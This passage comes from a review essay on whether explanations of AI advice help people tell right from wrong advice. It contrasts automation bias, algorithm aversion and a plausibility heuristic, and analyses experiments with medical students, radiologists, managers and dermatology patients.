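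Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the algorithm and another participant. They also found it when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the algorithm's errors were about half the size of people's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the algorithm's and the human predictions saw the algorithm do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the algorithm than people who had never seen its predictions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

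Participants who had expected the algorithm to do better were right to lose confidence in it. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar, and the algorithm would have earned an average of $1.78 from ten predictions, so it came that close less than a fifth of the time. But betting on their own predictions instead was a mistake, because those would have earned $1.38.

Here too, people received no reasons for individual predictions. They knew only that analysts had built the algorithm from data on hundreds of past students. Their confidence therefore changed because of the algorithm's record, not because of whether its reasoning made sense.

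### What each one predicts

Automation bias depends on the source being a machine, algorithm aversion depends on the machine having erred, and the plausibility heuristic depends on the content of the reasons. To compare them, suppose the loan officer receives the same rating with different explanations. An empty explanation might be that the applicant is high risk "because the system's assessment indicated a high risk of default". This is phrased as a reason but gives her nothing to compare with her mental model.

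The table shows how willing she would be to accept the rating if only one influence affected her. The last row covers the possibility that people find any explanation reassuring, whatever its content.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | High | High | High | High |
| Algorithm aversion, after an error | Low | Low | Low | Low |
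| Plausibility heuristic | Her usual level | Her usual level | Higher | Lower |
| Presence of an explanation | Her usual level | Higher | Higher | Higher |

Of the three, only the plausibility heuristic predicts that plausible and implausible explanations will have opposite effects on trust. An officer who relies on it could trust the system in one file and distrust it in the next, although the system has made no known error and is no less accurate than before. She could also reject a correct high-risk rating because the stated reason, that the person applied after midnight, sounded absurd. An officer with automation bias would accept that rating, and one with algorithm aversion would reject it even if the stated reason were two missed payments.

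If a colleague recommended turning down the midnight applicant for the same reason, an officer who relies on the heuristic should be about as doubtful.

Some evidence already fits only the heuristic's row. The employment counsellors became less confident when an explanation contained none of the causes they usually relied on, and no other row predicts a fall in the last column. The column for empty explanations is more of a problem for the heuristic.

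### Explanations without relevant content

Psychologists call an explanation that gives no information "placebic", after the placebo in a drug trial. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a stranger asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was small, saying only "I have to make copies" persuaded people about as often as a real reason did, but it did not help when the request was larger.

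In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic (empty) explanations in a prototype app that recommended food. People reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations were placebic or real, but the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users were as satisfied with placebic explanations as with ones they could act on. But satisfaction differs from trust, and people may like an explanation without letting it change their decision.

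*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that used LLMs as judges instead of people. A forecasting system predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the system's SHAP values into short written explanations. The same LLMs then judged which of four bands each forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always had the data and the SHAP values, and sometimes also had either the written explanation or a placebo, which was an explanation written for a different week.

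| | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. Their results suggest this but don't establish it. The increase with the placebo just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the placebo and the real explanation was too uncertain to show that the two had the same effect. In another experiment, adding the real explanation to the same information did not clearly raise confidence.

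The placebo also had content that people could judge. It explained the wrong week, but it was still a fluent account of how past consumption affects future consumption, and it might have seemed plausible to anyone who didn't compare it with the numbers. Someone relying on plausibility could therefore have become more confident. The experiment shows that confidence can rise when an explanation doesn't match the case, but it doesn't show that confidence rises when an explanation has no content.

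A further experiment tested whether the LLMs would notice unreliable forecasts. The researchers altered past consumption data so that it was too low for cold weeks and too high for warm ones, then ran the forecasting system and wrote new explanations. The explanations described the altered figures as though they made sense. The LLMs called 30% of these forecasts unreliable without a written explanation, but only 15% with one.

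The LLMs also rejected fewer good forecasts, wrongly calling 5% of them unreliable without an explanation and 1.7% with one. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 in both conditions, so the explanations seem mainly to have made the LLMs more lenient. That estimate is rough because it depends on only ten wrongly rejected forecasts. We would expect more leniency if any explanation reassured the judges, or if the explanations for good and bad forecasts sounded equally sensible. The experiment had no placebo, so we can't tell which happened.

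If people do trust advice more when the explanation is truly empty, the plausibility heuristic can't be the reason, because the explanation gives them nothing to compare with their beliefs. They may be using a simpler rule, that advice with a reason tends to be better than advice without one. That rule could work alongside the heuristic. The officer might gain a little confidence from seeing that the system has given reasons at all, then gain or lose more when she reads them.

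### People who barely read the explanation

People can't judge whether reasons are plausible unless they take in at least some of them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) expected participants to read the explanations carefully but found that many did not.

The analysis covered 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and made a final choice. One group saw no explanations. The others saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw that explanation did not follow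 it.

The hidden instruction may make people seem to read less than they do. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI system agreed with it, so people had little reason to look further. Across the study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the system agreed with them. They may have accepted this advice because they already believed it, and the reasons may have made little difference. If so, the plausibility of the reasons matters mainly when advice is unwelcome or when people have no view of their own.

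The plausibility heuristic is supposed to be quick, so quick decisions are compatible with it. Someone who sees "unpaid tuition fees" highlighted in red can recognise a likely dropout in two seconds. But people who glance at one or two reasons are not judging how well the whole explanation fits what they know, and we can't tell from the time they spend whether they noticed the explanation's content or only that there was one.

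The format of the explanations also mattered. When the AI system disagreed with someone's first choice, a written explanation multiplied the odds that they would switch by about 6.5, and a bar chart by about 4.9, compared with no explanation. Highlighting had no clear effect. Since the formats presented the same kind of information, this suggests that plausibility depends on more than the reasons given. People spent longest on the written explanations and may have taken in more of the reasons, or they may have thought a longer explanation showed more care.

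These comparisons are uncertain. The data are compatible with a written explanation multiplying the odds by anything from 2 to 22. The highlighting and no-explanation groups also took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the system's answers in advance and then wrote explanations to fit them. The groups with text and bar charts used a real prediction system.

Overall, Spillner and colleagues found that people switched to the system's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. People with no experience of AI who read written explanations could barely do so. They switched 77% of the time when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong. The experiment had no empty explanations, so we can't tell how much of their trust came from the content of the text.

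### When seeing the method leads people to overrule it

An explanation can also make people less willing to take good advice without seeming to lower their trust in its source. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had people manage an imaginary bread shop, deciding each day how many loaves to order before knowing how many they could sell. In each of 30 rounds, they made their own estimate, saw an AI system's recommendation, and chose between the two. They would have earned about 10% more on average if they had always followed the system.

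| Information about the AI system | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| A general introduction only | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside the user's own | 48.2% |

People who received both explanations followed the system clearly less often than those who received neither. People who saw only the calculation also followed it less often, but the evidence for that drop was weaker (p = 0.074). At the end, those who received both explanations reported slightly more trust in AI than those who received neither (4.33 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale), although that difference could be due to chance.

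Altintas and colleagues attribute the result to "computational overconfidence". In their view, people who saw the method realised they could work out the recommendation themselves, then wrongly concluded they could improve on it. The researchers inferred this from participants' comments and did not measure it. People may also have paid less attention because the combined explanation was longer.

This result matches a row in the table only if the explanation seemed implausible. That is possible, because the system was designed to maximise profit over many days, and the most profitable order isn't necessarily the best guess at tomorrow's demand. The researchers suspect that participants judged the system by how closely its orders matched each day's demand. By that standard, a sound method could look wrong. But the researchers did not ask participants how plausible they found the explanations,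 so the results can't distinguish disagreement with the method from participants' confidence that they could beat it.

Altintas and colleagues also describe a field study by DeStefano and colleagues (2022) at a retail company that was replacing its system for reordering stock. Staff couldn't interpret the new system, but they followed it more often than the old one, which used a simple weighted average. In interviews, managers said they had used what they knew about the old system to confirm opinions they already held. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison alone can't show that staff resisted the old system because they understood it. But the managers described doing something similar to the investors who picked out the reason they already believed and used it to overrule the prediction.

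### Confirmation bias and the illusion of explanatory depth

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. As with belief bias, the officer would start from a conclusion, and might, for example, decide to turn an applicant down and then search the applicant's file for missed payments. With the plausibility heuristic, the officer uses existing beliefs to judge something new and does not need to have reached a conclusion first.

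The difference is harder to see when the explanation concerns a general belief. The property experts who gave more weight to explanations that matched their belief about balconies were protecting that belief. They were also judging the explanations by how well they fitted it, so either name would describe what they did.

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how something works. Researchers usually expose it by asking people to explain the thing in detail. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a judge assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. The average rating was 5.35, but it was only 3.22 among people who first had to explain the process. For an algorithm that did the same job, the averages were 3.96 and 3.03. People felt they understood the judge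 much better than the algorithm, but having to explain the process reduced the gap from 1.39 points to 0.19.

Participants in that experiment received no advice or explanation, so they had nothing to accept or reject. But the illusion could strengthen the plausibility heuristic. An officer who overrates her knowledge of why people default will put too much weight on whether an explanation agrees with what she believes. The illusion may also contribute to algorithm aversion. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people distrust algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how human experts decide.

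### Where the categories overlap

A bank that records only which ratings its officers accept can't tell these influences apart, because an officer with automation bias and one who found the reasons convincing would leave the same record. Researchers can separate them by changing the reasons but not the rating, and by attributing the same reasons to a colleague instead of an AI system.

Many writers don't need such a fine distinction and use both terms more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "automation bias" for any over-reliance on AI systems. In this sense, an officer who accepts a wrong rating because its explanation is plausible has automation bias too. Sunstein and Gaffe use "algorithm aversion" just as broadly. They include people who want to stay in control or have moral objections to algorithms,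 and they list confirmation bias among the causes. In one of their examples, ride-sharing drivers choose where to work. A driver who ignores an app's suggestion because he believes the passengers are elsewhere is responding to the suggestion's content as well as its source.

Automation bias may also affect whether the officer opens the explanation at all, and the plausibility heuristic may affect her judgment once she does. In Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study, some participants followed an AI system because they had little idea of the answer, and others because they found the explanation agreeable.

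An implausible explanation can also lead to algorithm aversion if the officer takes it as proof that the system has made a mistake. Suppose she sees that the system marked someone down for applying after midnight and decides it must be broken, even though the rating may be right. The next day she may reject a rating based on two missed payments, a reason she would have accepted before.

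## Do explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong?

Many early experiments on explanations used AI systems that were more accurate than the people they advised. In these experiments, explanations can improve decisions just by persuading people to follow the system more often, even if people get no better at spotting its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, avoided this problem by using AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They did better with AI advice than alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

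Later experiments mostly show that explanations add little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles about tasks in which people chose between set options. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but a comparison covering 7,706 participants found only a small gain over advice alone. Even that gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger ones. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it showed which features mattered, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the prediction.

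A small average gain could mean that explanations hardly affect people, or that they help when the advice is right and do nearly as much harm when it is wrong. In the hundred cases at the start, explanations left the final score at 82 but halved the number of errors the user caught. Researchers can tell these two apart only by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Medical students choosing drugs

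Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did this with 257 students in the later years of a Chinese medical school. Each student chose which of five drugs to prescribe in 15 scenarios, giving 3,855 decisions in total, which the researchers call diagnoses. In each scenario, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from the LLM GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw a paragraph of medical reasons for the advice.

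The students' pay depended on how close their percentages were to the truth, so they had good reason to take the task seriously. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the bank the scenarios came from. In a preliminary test without its help, the students got 61.7% right.

The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the correct drug.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
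|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by the same researchers, gives the effects as +4.3 and −4.6 in its abstract. It appears to be the earlier version, since it has an unfinished table reference and a heading marked "OLD", while the 2025 paper cites a web page the researchers visited on 27 November 2025. The draft's own table also gives +6.3 and −4.9, so those are the better figures to use.

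GPT-4o was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so explanations raised the overall average by 3.3 points. If both effects had stayed the same size, explanations would have helped on average with any AI system that was right more than 44% of the time. A hospital that cared only about the total number of correct prescriptions would have wanted the explanations, although Khanna and colleagues call their result a paradox.

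A hospital that relied on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes might not. The next table divides the results by whether the student's first choice was right.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

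Explanations had large effects only when just one of the two, the student or GPT-4o, was right. In those cases, they moved the student about 14 points towards GPT-4o's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Students who had chosen the correct drug were likely to abandon it when GPT-4o disagreed, even without an explanation, and an explanation made them abandon it more often or more completely.

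Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. The researchers expected the percentages to make students more cautious about explained advice. But when GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered the probability students assigned to the correct drug by 6.6 points if they saw percentages and by 3.1 points if they saw a single drug. This difference could easily be due to chance. Percentages still seem to have offered some protection, since students who saw them with an explanation assigned the correct drug a probability of 11.6%, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single drug and no explanation.

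### How accurate did the students think GPT-4o was?

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate a student would have to believe GPT-4o was to justify how much she changed her mind. Suppose she starts by giving each of the five drugs a 20% chance of being right, and GPT-4o recommends one of them. If she thinks GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, she should raise that drug to 73%. If she raises it to 88%, she is acting as though GPT-4o were right 88% of the time.

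Students rarely start with equal percentages, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to adjust for their first beliefs. They assumed that when GPT-4o is wrong, it is equally likely to recommend any of the four wrong drugs. Then

π / (1 − π) = p / (1 − p) × 4a / (1 − a)

where

- p is the probability the student gave the recommended drug before seeing the advice
- π is the probability she gave it afterwards
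- a is the accuracy that would justify the change.

The researchers knew p and π for each decision, so they could solve for a. For example, a student who went from 30% to 85% would be treating GPT-4o as about 77% accurate. (The paper gives 85% for this example, apparently by mistake.)

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy when GPT-4o was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
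| Implied accuracy when GPT-4o was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that students treated explained advice as 15.2 points more accurate than it was (88.2% versus 73%), but that figure applies only to right advice. For wrong advice, the excess was 6.2 points. Students who saw no explanations also treated right advice as 10.9 points more accurate than it was, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points.

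It is also unclear how much of the excess was a mistake. Students were told only that GPT-4o's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 80% was consistent with the instructions. Some students may have learned medicine from the explanations too. A student reminded that her first choice was unsuitable for someone with high triglycerides could reasonably move towards the recommended drug without trusting GPT-4o more, but the formula would count the whole change as trust.

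These problems matter less for the comparison between students who saw explanations and those who didn't. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at distinguishing good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of belief changes by 0.084 when the advice was wrong but only 0.030 when it was right. However, when the advice was right, students had usually already given the recommended drug a higher probability, so they had less room to raise it.

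The implied accuracy figures, which take the starting point into account, show little change in how well students told right advice from wrong. Students treated right advice as more accurate than wrong advice by 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them. Explanations mainly made the students more lenient. This raised their average because the AI system was usually right, as with the lenient user in the hundred cases.

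Explanations made the students' certainty a slightly worse guide to whether GPT-4o was right. The certainty score is the sum of the squares of a student's five probabilities, so it is 0.2 for someone with no idea and 1 for someone who is sure. Explanations raised the score from 0.890 to 0.922 when GPT-4o was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong, which narrowed the gap between the two cases from 0.050 to 0.036.

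### More agreement without better decisions

In the medical experiment, the same AI system gave both right and wrong advice. The 2026 study that reported "plausibility heuristic substitution" instead varied the validity of the whole system. The researchers randomly assigned 921 managers who made pricing, lending or inventory decisions to one of five conditions, including no explanation and a feature-based explanation.

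In a study of managers, feature-based explanations raised reliance by 9.8 percentage points, but they also increased overconfidence and worsened simulated financial results by 0.14 standard deviations. The explanations improved decisions when the system was valid and did harm mainly when it was flawed. This pattern could mean that managers accepted any plausible explanation, or that they relied more on any system that gave reasons. The study appeared in a minor journal and deserves less weight than the better documented experiment with medical students.

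A field experiment by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington gives a less favourable result for explanations. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article on the first version of the research, reports that 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a competition for ideas to improve health. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw it with written reasons. The article presents the written reasons as especially effective because screeners were more likely to follow them.

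The researchers later became more critical. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) warn that written reasons may lead screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, recommendations improved screeners' decisions only when given without reasons, even though screeners followed recommendations with reasons more often.

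The problem arose mainly when the AI advised rejection. Screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow that advice, and they turned down more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should go forward. The researchers attribute this to explanations "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", which closely matches the plausibility heuristic. The imbalance may exist because early-stage ideas nearly always have gaps, so GPT-4 could find a sensible objection to almost any of them. But the experiment measured errors against the panel's opinion, and nobody yet knows which ideas would have worked.

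An explanation can also help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI system's help, with or without feature-based explanations. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct answer to wrong advice, and from a wrong answer to correct advice.

Matschak and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides an overall effect into the routes by which it might have arisen. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong answers. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects for correct advice, so the explanations did not clearly help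 people correct their own mistakes.

A loan officer could experience both effects while reviewing a single application. The system's reasons might help her see that it had overlooked a large deposit, but their professional appearance might also make her think that overruling it was no longer her job. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and just measured people's views of the system's transparency, competence and responsibility, so those views may not have caused the switches.

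*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that confidence can rise after an explanation without any gain in accuracy. The study asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time.

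| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the answer, and the explanation didn't improve their accuracy further. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The same people took part in every stage, so differences between groups can't account for this. But the explanation always came last, and the study had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without one, so the extra look alone might have made people more confident.

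In a second experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 80 people each received six right answers and four wrong ones from an AI system, presented in one of four formats. People who saw LLM-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, while those who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The differences between formats were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different systems. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) likewise found that LLM-written explanations made people rely more on AI advice, even when it was wrong, without making their decisions more accurate.

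### Logic questions

Cohen and colleagues got the opposite result with LSAT questions. They randomly assigned 80 people to four groups of 20. Everyone answered ten questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that the advice was right on six and wrong on four. The expert explanations in the table came from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
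|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given LLM explanations followed more of the right advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, so a general increase in trust can't explain the result. They were also the only group whose overall accuracy was well above the 60% they would have scored by accepting all of ChatGPT-5's advice.

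The result for wrong advice rests on few decisions. Each group had 20 people who saw four wrong answers each, and of those 80 answers, the group with explanations corrected 38 and the group without corrected 22. Even if we treat all those decisions as independent, the data are compatible with an improvement of about 5 to 35 percentage points. The paper also reports the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong advice, which suggests a copying error. The difference in overall accuracy is better supported, because the group with LLM explanations did better than each of the other groups in separate tests.

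LLM explanations may have helped with these questions because readers could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so someone who reads that a conclusion follows from the second sentence can reread that sentence. The loan officer would need an afternoon and the bank's records to make a similar check. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, readers first have to match a written description to a grid of shapes, which may be harder than solving part of the puzzle themselves.

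The experiments can't establish that this was the cause. They used different LLMs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT, and the newer one may have written more useful explanations. The researchers also counted wrong advice as corrected only if the person then chose the right answer. An explanation could therefore have raised the correction rate by showing people how to solve the question, even if it did not make the mistake more obvious. That would still be a real benefit, but it would not mean people had become better at judging whether advice is right.

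Even in this group, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

### Radiologists

Step-by-step explanations were also associated with better decisions in an experiment with specialists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), recruited 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans, writing the diagnosis in their own words. One group had no help. The other three saw output from GPT-4, with one group getting a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and the third a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

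Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. They were right 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis, though the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors.

Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, as the table shows.

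| GPT-4's output | Average length | Correct diagnoses (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 63 words | 15 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 13 (counting the first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 16 |

If the radiologists had always followed GPT-4, one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases would have raised their accuracy by 5 points, so better advice might explain most of the 7.2-point difference. The difference fell to 2.5 points when the researchers adjusted for the length of the output and answers, and for the time radiologists took. That adjustment may remove too much of the difference, since explanations could work partly by making people spend longer on a case. The researchers would have to show every group the same diagnoses to isolate the effect of the reasoning.

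The plain output sometimes included a brief explanation, so the study also compared short reasons with long ones. Length alone didn't produce better decisions. The list of five diagnoses was the longest output, and radiologists who saw it were right 9.7 percentage points less often than those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raised confidence without reliably helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. But GPT-4's first choice was also wrong more often on the list, so the format may not have caused the radiologists' lower accuracy.

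Radiologists can check some of an LLM's reasoning against the scan, so they may be more like the people answering LSAT questions than like the medical students. In dermatology experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), LLM explanations helped experienced doctors both when the AI system was right and when it was wrong, but misled lay users when it was wrong.

### When the reasons give a mistake away

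Explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong if the reasons given for wrong advice are noticeably worse. This seems to happen when people explain things to each other. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Christopher Schesch studied explanations that people gave their peers for answers to financial questions. According to Khanna and colleagues, the explanations favoured the spread of correct answers, mainly because people explained them more richly and listeners found those explanations more persuasive.

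Khanna and colleagues think their students could not benefit in the same way because GPT-4o's explanations were about equally rich whether it was right or wrong. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including subject and participants, so comparing them does not show that the different results came from replacing a human with an LLM. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, people corrected fewer mistakes with expert-written explanations than with LLM ones. But an expert's polished explanation would not contain the hesitations that might reveal that a peer was guessing.

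*Fool Me Once* (2024) reports an experiment that considered whether the explanation was correct separately from whether the advice was correct. 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system that sometimes made mistakes. They saw some of its advice alone and some with written explanations, visual explanations or both. The written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI.

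Explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the advice were both correct or both incorrect. Correct explanations for wrong advice misled people into accepting the advice, and explanations full of errors led them to doubt correct advice. This resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, in which an AI system's highlighting looks silly only when its answer is wrong. Making explanations more accurate would therefore not necessarily help. If an AI system listed only true facts about an X-ray but drew the wrong conclusion from them, a doctor who checked the facts would find no errors.

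In a trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. When the explanations were misleading, the students' confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. Khanna and colleagues' students, who were further into their training, did benefit from explanations of right advice, perhaps because they knew enough to recognise a good reason.

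### Did the researchers measure plausibility?

Most of these experiments measured how people responded to explanations, but not how plausible people found them. Matschak and colleagues measured how transparent and competent the AI system seemed. Cohen and colleagues asked people to rate how clear the explanations were, how well they understood them and how much they trusted them. LLM explanations got the highest ratings on all three in the LSAT experiment, but an explanation can be clear and still conflict with what the reader believes.

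The researchers in the innovation study blame persuasive text for the screeners' failure to overrule GPT-4. Persuasiveness fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of plausibility, but the study compared recommendations with and without reasons, which can't show that the reasons persuaded screeners by matching their mental models. The interviews with managers suggested that mechanism but didn't test it.

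Khanna and colleagues build a similar idea into their theory, in which an explanation multiplies the weight a student gives to the advice by exp(λq). Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. They assume that the average q is the same for right and wrong advice, because GPT-4o writes its explanation from the case without being given the correct answer. But the facts of a case may support the right drug better than the wrong one, so the explanation for the wrong one could seem weaker to a student who knows those facts. The LSAT result suggests that LLM explanations are not always equally convincing.

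Explanations affected the students most when GPT-4o recommended something other than the drug they had first chosen, so they can't have been persuaded just because they already agreed with the conclusion. They may still have found the reasons plausible, since a student who prefers one drug can know good arguments for another. Ratings from a separate group of students, as in the Tom W. study, would have shown whether explanations for right advice fitted students' knowledge better than explanations for wrong advice.

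## Does expertise protect against plausible but wrong explanations?

If people judge explanations by comparing them with their mental models, those with more accurate models should reject more bad explanations. A loan officer with twenty years' experience would reject a low-risk rating based on a missing phone number, while a trainee in his first week might assume that the AI system knew something he didn't. But experience should also lead the officer to reject some good explanations, such as a valid warning about midnight applications that the trainee would accept. And if loan officers in general wrongly see junior surgeons as risky borrowers, the experienced officer will probably be more confident in that mistake than the trainee.

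An expert can be better than a novice at telling right advice from wrong and still make worse decisions. Suppose a system rates 100 applicants and gets 80 right. Compared with a trainee, an experienced officer rejects 8 more of the 20 wrong ratings but also 10 more of the 80 right ones. She then makes two fewer correct decisions than the trainee.

Several studies fit both parts of this prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people used an AI system's suggestions to judge whether tutors had responded correctly. Experienced tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions, while novices accepted more wrong ones but were more accurate overall. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), earlier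 research found that experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

### Laypeople judging moles

The largest study to compare laypeople with doctors appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments. In the first, 623 laypeople decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, which the researchers chose so that the AI system was right about ten and wrong about two.

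Everyone saw the system's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only these, and the others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the system's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain that diagnosis.

The table shows how much the system's help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

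| What people saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding LLM explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would raise overall accuracy with any system that was right more than about 58% of the time. This one was right 83% of the time, so the laypeople who saw LLM explanations improved the most overall, by 7.7 points. They also lost the most accuracy when the system was wrong, as did the medical students choosing drugs.

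### Physicians diagnosing skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 images and typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each. When the system was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any type of explanation, so the abstract is too generous when it says that they benefited from LLM explanations whether or not the system was right.

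Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the physicians resisted bad advice. But the physicians had very little accuracy to lose, because their first diagnosis, made without help, was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without changing her score. The laypeople had only two options, so whenever wrong advice changed their minds, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

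Because the two tasks were not comparable, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants who answered correctly only when the system was right "deferential". After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.
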